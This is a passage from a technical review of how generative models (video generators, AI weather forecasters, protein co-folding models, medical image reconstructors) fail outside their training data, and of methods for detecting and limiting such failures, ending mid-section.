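In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave several video generators, including Google's Veo 3 and the open models Wan and Cosmos, a picture of a sports ball in mid-air and a prompt to drop it. They calculated the effective gravity as $2h/t^2$ for a ball that falls from height $h$ in time $t$. The average ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², depending on the model, while the true value is 9.81. At 1.81 m/s², the average for the smaller Wan model, a ball takes 1.5 seconds to fall 2 metres instead of 0.64. Larger versions of a model typically produced slower falls than smaller ones.

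Because a video has no absolute clock, these clips could simply be in slow motion. To test this, one speed-up factor per model was calculated from 30 clips and applied to 45 others. The average gravity of several models moved closer to 9.81 m/s², but individual clips still varied widely.

Another test used two balls dropped in the same scene. The squares of their fall times must have the same ratio as the heights, so a ball dropped from 4 metres takes twice as long as one dropped from 1 metre, on any planet and at any playback speed. The generators broke this rule too, which slow motion can't explain.

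Internet video surely contains plenty of falling balls, so this is probably not extrapolation. A little extra training also reduced the error: after the smaller Wan model was trained on 100 clips of a single falling ball, the average gravity in its videos rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The improvement carried over to scenes with two balls and to balls on slopes, which were not in those clips.

### Requests for a particular gravity

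A generator asked for a gravity outside its training range, such as 5 or 20 m/s², might fall back on one default, like Earth's gravity, whatever the request. It might instead copy the nearest value it learned, as the models trained on simulated balls did.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested both guesses on three older open video models in *PhysWeep*. They requested values for gravity, friction, bounciness and three other quantities, including values that are common in everyday video and values that are rare. They then tracked the object in each output and fitted the corresponding law of motion to its path. The same procedure recovered the right values almost exactly on clips from a simulator.

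Neither guess was right. In several cases the value depended on the random seed, the number that determines the noise used in sampling. With one seed, the model CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² for every requested value between 5 and 15 m/s², and with another seed about 7.1 m/s². Each fall was a smooth parabola. Averaging over seeds would hide this, because no single clip has the average gravity. The noise appears to determine the gravity, much as it determined the face in the earlier experiments.

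For 10 of the 18 pairs of model and quantity, no clip contained motion clear enough to measure. The seed effect was decisive in five of the eight pairs that had enough data. The scenes were plain drawings of disks and springs, probably far from anything in the models' training data. Newer generators might respond better.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models on realistic household scenes, such as a book sliding into a can. Each prompt stated the gravity, the friction and the starting speed. To find the values that a generated video followed, they simulated the same scene repeatedly with different values and picked the closest match. They varied one quantity at a time, because the motion often doesn't determine the quantities separately. A book sliding on a level table slows down at a rate of friction times gravity, so doubling one and halving the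 other gives the same motion.

The scoring was fairly lenient. In each scene, Li and colleagues kept only the tenth of the videos whose motion gave the clearest estimate, whether or not that estimate was right. They counted a kept video with unmeasurable motion as a 100% error. The table shows five of the ten models. The last column gives the share of scene pairs in which the model got both outcomes right, among the pairs that could be judged. The scenes in each pair differ by a small change, such as a faster book, that should change the outcome, such as whether a can tips over.

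| Model | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error | Both outcomes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 23.1% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 12.3% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 86.5% | 77.0% | 63.9% | 13.7% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 30.7% |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| Real simulations | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | – |

MiniMax-H3 had the smallest gravity error, but when a prompt specified the Moon's gravity (about 1.6 m/s²), the motion in its video matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s². Across the ten models, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for real simulations. The models' response to the requested gravity had saturated, as had the response to requested size in the eight pre-trained image generators, whose circles hardly changed.

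Scores for visual similarity to the correct video did not reflect these failures. A video that repeated the first frame throughout beat all ten models on three standard similarity measures. PhysRVG, which its developers had trained further to improve its physics, scored best of the ten on two of those measures, but its objects barely moved.

Checking only the outcome is also too lenient, because an outcome such as a can tipping over may occur under many different values of gravity. Among 2,385 results with both a gravity estimate and a judged outcome, 929 had the right outcome despite a large error in gravity, and only 48 had the wrong outcome despite a small error.

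Li and colleagues then trained one of the models further on simulated videos of 16 kinds of interaction and tested it on four others. Its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. The new interactions involved familiar objects and values, so the test was closer to recombination than extrapolation.

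### How often ordinary videos break physical laws

Several teams have tested current video generators on everyday scenes, without trying to go outside the training data. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) had five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, continue 2,486 real videos of physical processes, such as pouring or cutting, from the first frame and a caption. People found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the generated third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones.

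*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured quantities such as positions, speeds and energy in videos from six models. Scores for mechanics and conservation laws ranged from 18.7 to 30.0 out of 100. The best model at following the prompt, Seedance 2.5, scored 96.8 on that task when it started from a picture. The researchers manually set the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the videos were correct. Scenes with robots, hidden objects or moving cameras lowered the physical scores by an average of 7% for videos generated from text and 11% for videos generated from a picture.

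Other tests found a similar gap between showing the right objects and making them behave correctly. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Veo 3 scored 0.98 for objects and 0.68 for physics, and Sora 2 scored 0.95 and 0.69. *CRONOS* (2026) tested only open models, and only on basic events such as falls and collisions. The best model succeeded in 36% of cases, and most succeeded in fewer than 20%. Changing the background or the camera angle changed the results substantially, though neither should affect the physics.

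These tests judge videos in different ways, which affects their results. Chen and colleagues compared their measurements with scores from an AI model that watched the same videos. The model gave the top score 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for the measurements. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed about three quarters of the faulty third-person videos in the study by Zhang and colleagues. In Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment, another AI judge gave a perfect score to a clip that had turned into noise.

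Asking for a violation of physics is closer to deliberate extrapolation, since real footage contains none. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026) tested generators of video with sound on 268 ordinary prompts and 53 that requested a specific violation. On the violation prompts, the score for doing what the prompt described fell by 68.5% for Seedance, 47.7% for Veo 3.1 and 44.9% for Kling 3.0 Omni. The paper attributes Seedance's drop to its tendency to produce normal physics whatever the prompt specifies, so a generator can also fail by following physics too closely. The other two followed physics less well on ordinary prompts and also followed instructions poorly.

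### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Weather allows a cleaner test, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the records and train again. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI forecaster trained on a reconstruction of past global weather. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. They then tested how both versions forecast real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

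The version trained without strong storms saturated. It forecast a storm that stayed near Category 2, the strongest class left in its training data. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so the usual measures of forecast skill did not reveal this failure.

Other versions of FourCastNet were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, so the model needed examples of strong storms but could learn from those in other regions.

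In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested already trained models on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any at the same place in the training years. The AI forecasters GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were less accurate on these records than the leading European physics-based model. They predicted heat records that were too cool and cold records that were too warm, again erring toward familiar values, and the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

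FourCastNet, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, so none is a generative model in the sense of the earlier sections. Like the deterministic fluid solver, they tend to predict averages, which weakens extremes even for familiar weather. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that samples many possible forecasts. That gives it more chances to include an extreme storm, but only if it assigns such storms some probability. The two experiments above don't show whether a diffusion forecaster would, and the published tests of GenCast on cyclones did not remove strong storms from its training data.

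### Binding sites that can no longer bind

Drug researchers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. A co-folding model takes the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and returns the positions of all the atoms. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 generate these positions by diffusion. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an older system, predicts them directly.

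Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested all four in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. One of their test cases was CDK2, an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removing most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The models still placed ATP in the pocket as before. When the amino acids were instead replaced with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, the predictions shifted somewhat but remained strongly biased toward the original site.

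This test is hard to interpret because a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere even if it doesn't bind, though the model can report low confidence. Still, if the models had responded to the chemistry, one would expect the ligand to move elsewhere once the pocket had nothing to hold it. More likely, they placed it based on the rest of the protein, since public archives contain many enzymes of this family with ATP or a similar molecule in the same place.

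Results on unaltered proteins support the same conclusion. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy depended strongly on how closely a new case resembled one in the training data.

The 2024 paper introducing AlphaFold 3 reports some physical errors. Many molecules have two mirror-image forms, and biology usually uses only one. On a standard test set, the model returned the wrong form 4.4% of the time, even though its input specified the right one. It also sometimes produced overlapping atoms. These non-physical outputs occurred on fairly ordinary inputs, whereas the altered pockets test whether the output responds to a change in the physics.

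### Invented anatomy in medical images

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed incorrect reconstructions in medical images in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025). They define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person who uses the output. The definition covers both harmful and harmless errors, and a harmless one can become harmful if a doctor later relies on the same image for another purpose.

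Unlike older errors, these look plausible. If a CT scanner can't tilt far enough, the image has streaks, which any radiologist recognises. The review contrasts this with a CT image that an AI system had sharpened from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The sharpened image contained two loops of bowel and plaque-like features that were not in the patient. Nobody could have known this without the full-resolution scan, which the sharpening is meant to replace in practice. An AI system that makes fewer errors than a conventional one could therefore still lead to worse care if doctors catch fewer of its errors.

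Some hallucinations result directly from gaps in the training data. In their review, Granstedt and colleagues describe systems that translate one type of medical scan into another. A system trained only on healthy patients has no examples of how a tumour should look in the second type of scan, so when it receives a scan of someone with a tumour, whatever it draws there is a guess. They conclude that hallucinations should be expected in such cases. They also cite a system that, when translating between two kinds of MRI scan, added tumours that the original scan did not show.

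Training on more patients can't always fix this. PET scans show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, while CT scans show how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, and a PET signal doesn't determine a CT value. Suppose one PET signal comes equally often from two tissues, with CT values of 0 and 100. A network trained with squared error returns 50, which matches neither tissue. A perfect diffusion model returns 0 half the time and 100 half the time, so it shows the wrong tissue for half of these patients, even though every image looks real. The review advises against using generative models for this kind of translation.

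The same limit applies to any scan that a hospital shortens to save time or reduce radiation. The measurements contain less information about the patient, and the system fills in the rest from other people's scans. It has to invent more as the measurements decrease, until the result looks odd enough for experts to notice. The review suggests that predicting half of a body part from a scan of the other half might reach that point.

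Systems that generate images of nonexistent patients, for example to train other software, make similar mistakes. Some have drawn an eye with several optic discs, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, although a real eye has only one. The review gives many such examples but no overall failure rate. Calculating one would require complete reference scans, and what counts as plausible depends on the observer.

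### Usable paths with the wrong lengths

Errors like these can occur without extrapolation. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to plan paths through a simple maze. The lengths of the training paths were spread evenly between 3.80 and 4.65, a spread an engineer might choose to control how much power a robot uses. The model produced usable paths through the same maze, but too many of them were long.

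No single path need be wrong, so checking paths one by one would not reveal the error. It is a fault in the distribution, and the researchers trace it to small local errors. Take a straight path of 100 steps, each 0.04 long, for a total length of 4. If the planner moves the points alternately 0.005 to the left and 0.005 to the right, each step also goes 0.01 sideways, and its length becomes

$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.0412$$

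The whole path is now about 4.12 long, or 3% longer, though it looks almost the same. Errors in the other direction don't cancel this, because a sideways shift either way makes a straight path longer. Training didn't penalise the extra length itself, only errors in the denoised path.

The team found a similar drift in a diffusion model of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. They trained it only on positions, from motions with evenly spread energies. The generated motions had too much energy on average. Small errors in position become errors in velocity, and because kinetic energy depends on velocity squared, random errors raise it more often than they lower it.

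To test this explanation, Nishi and colleagues imitated a diffusion model's errors without using the model's samples. They replaced short pieces of each training path with similar pieces from other paths, added a little noise and measured the path lengths again. The length distribution of these damaged paths closely matched the planner's, including the position of its peak. They set the method's one adjustable number, the strength of the damage, to match the trained model's overall error. Varying this number changed the shape of the predicted distribution little.

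The drift also appeared with artificial data in which a single number $r$ generates each sequence. One example is the tent map, in which each value is $r$ times the smaller of the previous value and its distance from 1. Near $r = 2$ the sequence is chaotic, so a tiny early error changes everything after it. The trained model produced too many sequences with $r$ between about 1.1 and 1.4 and too few above 1.5. There was hardly any drift for smooth sine waves, where nearby values of $r$ give similar sequences. Other kinds of model, including variational autoencoders, also shifted the distribution on these artificial tasks, though the researchers don't yet have predictions for those models.

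Training the planner on more short paths barely helped and sometimes made things worse, because it changes how often each length occurs in training but not the local errors that lengthen the paths. Conditioning on the desired length worked well for the artificial sequences but only partly for the maze and the pendulum. The most consistent improvement came from re-encoding the data so that small errors shortened as many paths as they lengthened.

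## Methods that detect extrapolation, and how well they work

A detector finds only the faults that change its signal, so checking paths one at a time would miss that the maze planner produces too many long ones. A user may want to know whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the output is wrong, or how large the error is, and answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A good denoiser handles new photographs well, while video generators get falling balls wrong even though falling balls are a familiar subject. If five views of one beam imply five different widths, the output must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which width is closest to the truth.

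Detectors often measure something related to whether an input lies outside the training data, rather than measuring that directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined detectors built on image classifiers. Some flag an image when the classifier is unsure which label to choose, others when the image's features inside the classifier are far from those of the training images. In one demonstration, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar using feature distance. The detector scored 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs and their features overlapped.

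That score is the AUROC, the usual measure for detectors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar or faulty case gets a higher alarm signal than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score far below 0.5 means the signal separates the two groups but tends to be higher for normal cases.

### Likelihood

Some generative models, such as normalizing flows, can calculate the probability density they assign to any input. A model that has learned its training data well should assign low density to unfamiliar inputs, so low density would be a good sign of extrapolation.

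Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign a higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images like it. They trained the flow model Glow on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in an image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

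| Training set | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

A house-number image has 3,072 values, so a gap of about 1.1 bits per value adds up to 3,300 bits. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a density about $10^{990}$ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for house numbers, so outliers didn't cause the gap. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, behaved the same way. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

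A perfect model can show this effect too. Suppose the pixels in the training images are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned exactly that distribution. The log-density at a pixel value $x$ is then $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. On training images $x^2$ averages 1, and on unfamiliar images with the same mean and half the standard deviation it averages 0.25, so the unfamiliar images have a higher log-density by 0.375 nats, or 0.54 bits, per pixel. A model trained on the narrower images instead gives the wider ones 2.2 bits per pixel less than its own, which matches the one-sidedness. A uniform grey image gets the highest density, although the training distribution would practically never produce one.

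Nalisnick and colleagues derived a more general formula of this type for flows that change volumes by the same factor everywhere. In their formula, the gap in likelihood depends on the means and variances of the two datasets and on the curvature of the model's log-density. In ordinary flows, the log-likelihood is the log-density of the code plus a term for how much the flow stretches volumes around the input. House numbers got slightly less likely codes, but the volume term more than offset this. Flows with a constant volume term still gave house numbers higher likelihoods, so that term can't be the whole cause.

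A related explanation is image complexity. Bits per dimension also measure how small an ideal compressor based on the model could make the image file. A house number on a plain wall compresses well under almost any model because neighbouring pixels are alike. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues also cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who attribute the effect to the design of the flows' affine steps. These explanations are compatible, but none accounts for every case.

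*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the main ways to repair likelihood-based detection: comparing the likelihood with that of a second model, subtracting an allowance for the input's complexity, checking whether several models agree, or measuring how much the likelihood would rise if the model adapted to the input being tested. The paper still treats the paradox, in which unfamiliar inputs can receive higher likelihoods than familiar ones, as a limit on this approach. Stopping training early may help, since *OOD Detection with immature Models* found that partly trained flows mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. But Nalisnick and colleagues saw the paradox throughout training, so this remedy probably depends on the datasets and the exact score.

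*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) corrects the ordering without retraining the flow. The method compares each input with a stored bank of familiar examples and disturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. Disturbing an image makes it more complex, which lowers its likelihood. The correction works on standard benchmarks, and also when the flow receives only noise in place of the image. This suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the bank, and that the flow mostly converts an amount of noise into a likelihood.

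The problem may be specific to images and similar data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tables of measurements. All these tests only measure how well a likelihood identifies inputs from a different dataset. A likelihood could do this perfectly without indicating whether the model's output for a given input is good.

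### Reconstruction error

A simpler method measures the difference between an input and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The difference should be large for unfamiliar inputs, because the decoder has learned to produce only things like its training examples. Agarwala and colleagues point out that the method fails because autoencoders also reconstruct many unfamiliar inputs well.

The one-matrix autoencoder trained on the single example (0.6, 0.8) shows why reconstruction error can miss extrapolation. Its error on the input (1, 0) is 0.8, which would trigger an alarm, but it reproduces the input (6, 8) exactly, even though that is ten times the training example. The error measures only the part of the input that the autoencoder can't represent. An autoencoder that has learned edges and textures general enough for any picture can represent nearly everything, so its error can be low even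 on pictures unlike its training data.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained an autoencoder on video from 200 simulated tasks, such as robot arms and arcade games. They then tested it, along with widely used autoencoders, on frames from ten of those tasks and ten new ones. The table gives the reconstruction quality in decibels.

| Autoencoder | Ten of the 200 tasks | Ten new tasks |
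|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 200 tasks | 38.3 | 17.3 |
| Wan 2.1 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Cosmos | 32.8 | 32.7 |

The specialised autoencoder's typical pixel error rises from about 1% to 14% of the brightness range on new tasks, so reconstruction error works as an alarm. The other autoencoders were trained on far larger and more varied collections, and their error barely changes. Accurate reconstruction of new scenes is desirable in an autoencoder, but it is a problem when a second network works on the codes. That network may have been trained on only the 200 tasks, and it would receive clean codes for unfamiliar scenes with no warning. Likewise, reconstruction error would not have flagged the doodles that face-trained diffusion models rebuilt at 32 decibels.

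Reconstruction error can also measure how wrong an output is, but only when the correct output is the input itself. When a network turns a PET scan into a CT scan, there is no correct CT scan to compare the output with.

Another signal is the path an input follows over repeated passes through an autoencoder. In the toy autoencoder $1.5x - 0.5x^3$, the starting values 0.9 and 0.1 both end at 1, but the first travels a distance of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Fumero and colleagues used the paths of latent codes to identify unusual inputs. An input that the autoencoder returns unchanged has no path to measure, so this signal should also miss unusual inputs that the network happens to rebuild well.

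### Unsteady estimates during denoising

When a diffusion sample is heading for one cluster of the data, the estimate of the clean image soon settles. Between two clusters, a small shift in the state can swing the estimate from one towards the other. Aithal and colleagues turned this into a detector for mode interpolation. Its signal is the variance of the estimate over a chosen range of $n$ steps:

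$$\text{signal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left(\hat{x}_0^{(t)} - \text{mean}\right)^2$$

Suppose the last five estimates of one sample are 2.01, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00, and those of another are 1.62, 1.45, 1.58, 1.41 and 1.50. The variances are about 0.00002 and 0.006, so the second is nearly 400 times the first.

The researchers labelled the generated samples as good or faulty and set a threshold on the signal.

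| Generated data | Faulty samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points from a grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Images of simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

The share of faulty images left after filtering depends on these rates and on how common the faults are. If 5% of the shape images are faulty, a batch of 1,000 contains 50. The filter removes 47 or 48 of them and about as many good images, so 0.3% of the remaining images are faulty. The hands test used 88 hands with five fingers and 40 with too many or too few, so nearly one in three was malformed. After filtering, about one in ten of the remaining hands would be malformed.

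The useful range of steps also differed between datasets. It was the last 15 steps for the numbers and the last 20 for the grid, but steps 850 to 700 for the shapes, in a process that counts down from 1,000, because the image had largely settled by then. Someone with a new model would need labelled failures to find the right range and threshold. When Aithal and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own output, the signal beat random filtering on the grid, the shapes and handwritten digits. They did not compare it with another detector.

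This test measures whether the output is wrong, and every input was ordinary noise. It doesn't cover outputs that are steadily wrong. If a model draws a circle of radius 24 when asked for 30, its estimate may settle early and then stop changing.

### Training a flow to take crooked paths

The velocity that a flow-matching model learns usually changes smoothly with the condition, so an invalid condition near the valid ones produces a sampling path that looks as orderly as theirs. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) therefore change the training so that invalid conditions produce irregular paths.

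For each valid condition $c$ in training, the method constructs an invalid one, $\tilde{c}$, close by. It usually does so by moving $c$ a small distance in whichever direction increases the model's error most. The ordinary loss keeps the predicted velocity for $c$ near the target velocity $u$. An extra penalty applies unless the velocity for $\tilde{c}$ is worse by at least a margin $m$:

$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert u - v(c)\rVert - \lVert u - v(\tilde{c})\rVert + m\right)$$

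Another term of the same form does this for the direction of the velocity. The penalty stops once the model reaches the margin, so training does not push the velocities towards infinity.

At sampling time, the signal is the distance between the path and a straight path at constant speed with the same start and end, added up over the steps. In one dimension, a path through 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 scores 0, and one through 0, 0.6, 1.3, 1.4 and 1 scores 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.65 = 1.8. Calculating the signal adds about 0.8% to the compute used for sampling.

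The table gives AUROCs for three kinds of test. In the spiral test, valid conditions lie on a spiral in the plane and invalid ones lie elsewhere. In the weather test, a model forecasts a temperature map six hours ahead, and the invalid inputs contain artificial hot spots in historically cold regions. In the digit test, a model turns handwritten digits into house numbers, and the invalid inputs are pictures of clothes or Japanese characters.

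| Test | Likelihood, ordinary flow | Path signal, ordinary flow | Disagreement among three flows | Path signal, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, generating points | 0.493 | 0.495 | – | 0.981 |
| Spiral, predicting the next points | 0.566 | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Temperature maps | 0.512 | 0.599 | 0.863 | 0.991 |
| Digits, against clothes | 0.529 | 0.527 | – | 0.955 |
| Digits, against Japanese characters | 0.516 | 0.513 | – | 0.860 |

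The gain comes from the training, since the path signal hardly works on an ordinary flow. The training barely changed accuracy on valid inputs. The squared error of the temperature forecasts was 0.00082, against 0.00081 for the ordinary flow. Averaging three flows lowered the error to 0.00067 but took three times the computation. On the digits, building the invalid conditions from altered pictures raised the scores to 0.987 and 0.892.

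Tsakonas and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction. They measure the signal on valid conditions kept out of training and place the threshold so that only 5% of valid inputs set off the alarm. This guarantee holds for any shape of the signal's distribution, provided new valid inputs come from the same source. It doesn't limit missed alarms, so they measured those and found that 1.6% of the temperature maps with hot spots didn't set off the alarm.

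These tests measure whether a condition is unfamiliar, not whether the forecast is wrong, and an artificial hot spot is easier to define than a natural extreme. The paper cites FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 storms as motivation, but no experiment tests whether the method would flag such a storm. The baselines are also fairly weak, since the main comparison excludes detectors that require a separate network.

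### Capacity and curvature of the Jacobian

Another method looks at how the finished image responds to small changes in the starting code, rather than following the sampling path. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, did this for two large latent diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. The full Jacobian of such a generator is too large to compute, so they shifted the code slightly along a few random directions and recorded how the output changed.

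They took two numbers from this small Jacobian. Capacity is the logarithm of the factor by which the generator expands a small volume of codes. Curvature is how fast the most sensitive direction rotates as the code moves. At the code (0.1, 0.1), the two-number toy decoder from the first section shrinks a small area of codes to about 3% of its size, and the output responds most to $z_1$. At (5, 3), it shrinks the area to 0.5%, and the output responds almost entirely to $z_2$, so the most sensitive direction has rotated nearly a quarter turn between the two codes.

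The researchers generated images from ordinary prompts and from contradictory ones, such as a chicken with teeth or a penguin flying over mountains. They also measured the amount of fine detail in the image change along the most sensitive direction. The table gives the rank correlations of capacity and curvature with this amount, including the FLUX.1 figures from Liang and colleagues' conference poster.

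| Model and prompts | Capacity and detail | Curvature and detail |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, ordinary | 0.836 | 0.413 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, contradictory | 0.824 | 0.083 |
| FLUX.1, ordinary | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| FLUX.1, contradictory | 0.780 | 0.269 |

The generator's most sensitive direction turns fastest where it controls fine detail when prompts are ordinary, but this link weakens or nearly disappears when prompts are contradictory. The link between capacity and detail remains. In Stable Diffusion, contradictory prompts raised the detail in the most sensitive direction by about 60% but hardly changed the detail in the finished images. With these prompts, moving smoothly between two noise samples also produced an 18% longer path through the final latent images, with bigger jumps.

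Curvature divided by detail had an AUROC of 0.816 at separating 500 ordinary images from 500 contradictory ones. Curvature alone scored 0.427 and capacity alone 0.199, and the paper lists both as failures. This is misleading for capacity, because reversing the sign of its signal gives 0.801, almost as good as the ratio. Curvature stays near chance either way, which fits poorly with the paper's statement that both quantities surge on unusual prompts.

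The signal also depends on the model drawing something strange. When Liang and colleagues asked for water flowing upwards, the models often drew ordinary water, and the geometry stayed normal. The detector would miss these failures to follow the prompt. It would also flag strange images that a user wanted, such as a chicken with teeth. The detector is too slow to run during normal use.

### World models

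Robots and game-playing programs can plan with a world model, a generator that predicts the next video frames from the current ones and a chosen action. Hansen and Wang built one with 350 million weights. An autoencoder turns each frame into a code. A flow-matching network called the dynamics model predicts the next code from the past codes and the action, and the decoder turns that code into a frame.

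They trace failures to different parts of this chain:

- The encoder and decoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one before any prediction begins. In one maze, the player and the goal came out in the right places, but the walls belonged to a maze from training.
- The dynamics model can ignore the action, a form of saturation. To detect this, the researchers shuffled the actions among examples. If the error grew by less than 10%, they counted the actions as ignored.
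- Over a long rollout, impossible events can appear, such as a ball in the game Pong that jumps back into play after a point. They counted a rollout as failed if it was no closer to the true video than a frozen copy of the last frame.

They tested three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. Round-trip error is the difference between the predicted code and the code produced by decoding it and encoding the result. Flow instability is how much the clean estimate moves in the later sampling steps, much like the signal of Aithal and colleagues. Seed disagreement is how far predictions from different starting noise spread apart. All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so they divided each by the typical amount of motion.

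| Signal | AUROC, action ignored | AUROC, rollout failed |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed disagreement | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion detects failed rollouts nearly as well as the best signal and better than the round-trip error. The definition of failure probably explains this. When almost nothing moves, a frozen frame is a nearly perfect prediction and hard to beat, so rollouts of quiet scenes fail more often. The signals are also large in those scenes because they are divided by a small amount of motion. They have a clearer advantage over the amount of motion in detecting ignored actions.

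Hansen and Wang also compared the signals with the size of the error on 9,000 held-out video sequences. All three had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.8 in magnitude. This goes further than the AUROC tests, which measure only whether the signals detect an error. But the quality score still uses the frozen frame as its reference, so motion may account for part of this correlation too.

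The researchers argue that such failures come mainly from gaps in the training data, and they used the round-trip error to decide what to record next. The model generated the results of several action sequences, and the simulator carried out the one with the highest predicted error. They collected 50 recordings per task this way and the same number by other methods, then trained the model further on each set. The table shows results on the ten new tasks. Video quality is relative to a frozen frame, and the task score runs from 0 to 1.

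| Further training | Video quality | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Recordings with no actions | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Recordings with random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Recordings chosen by the signal | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Recordings of people playing | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |

Most of the improvement in video quality came from training on any varied recordings of the new tasks, since random actions improved it nearly as much as the signal did. The signal's advantage is clearer in the task scores, but each score is an average of only three attempts per task, and the model scored better with no further training than after training on random actions.

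When the researchers retrained only the dynamics model on the random-action recordings and left the encoder and decoder unchanged, the video was still 11.3 decibels worse than a frozen frame. Most of the failure on new tasks therefore came from the encoder and decoder, because the model had encoded the scene incorrectly before predicting anything.

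## Methods that limit the damage, and how well they work

Detecting a bad output doesn't improve it. One way to improve outputs is to record more data where the model fails, as Hansen and Wang did for their world model. The methods below use the existing training data. They rule out or penalize some outputs, correct outputs against live measurements, or change what the model learns. Clipping and thresholding, which keep pixel values in range, are simple hard constraints.

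### Fields that obey a law whatever the weights

The divergence of a magnetic field $B$ is zero at every point. A network that outputs the three components of $B$ separately will satisfy this only roughly. Physicists have long avoided the problem by working with another field, the vector potential $A$, and calculating $B$ from it as a curl:

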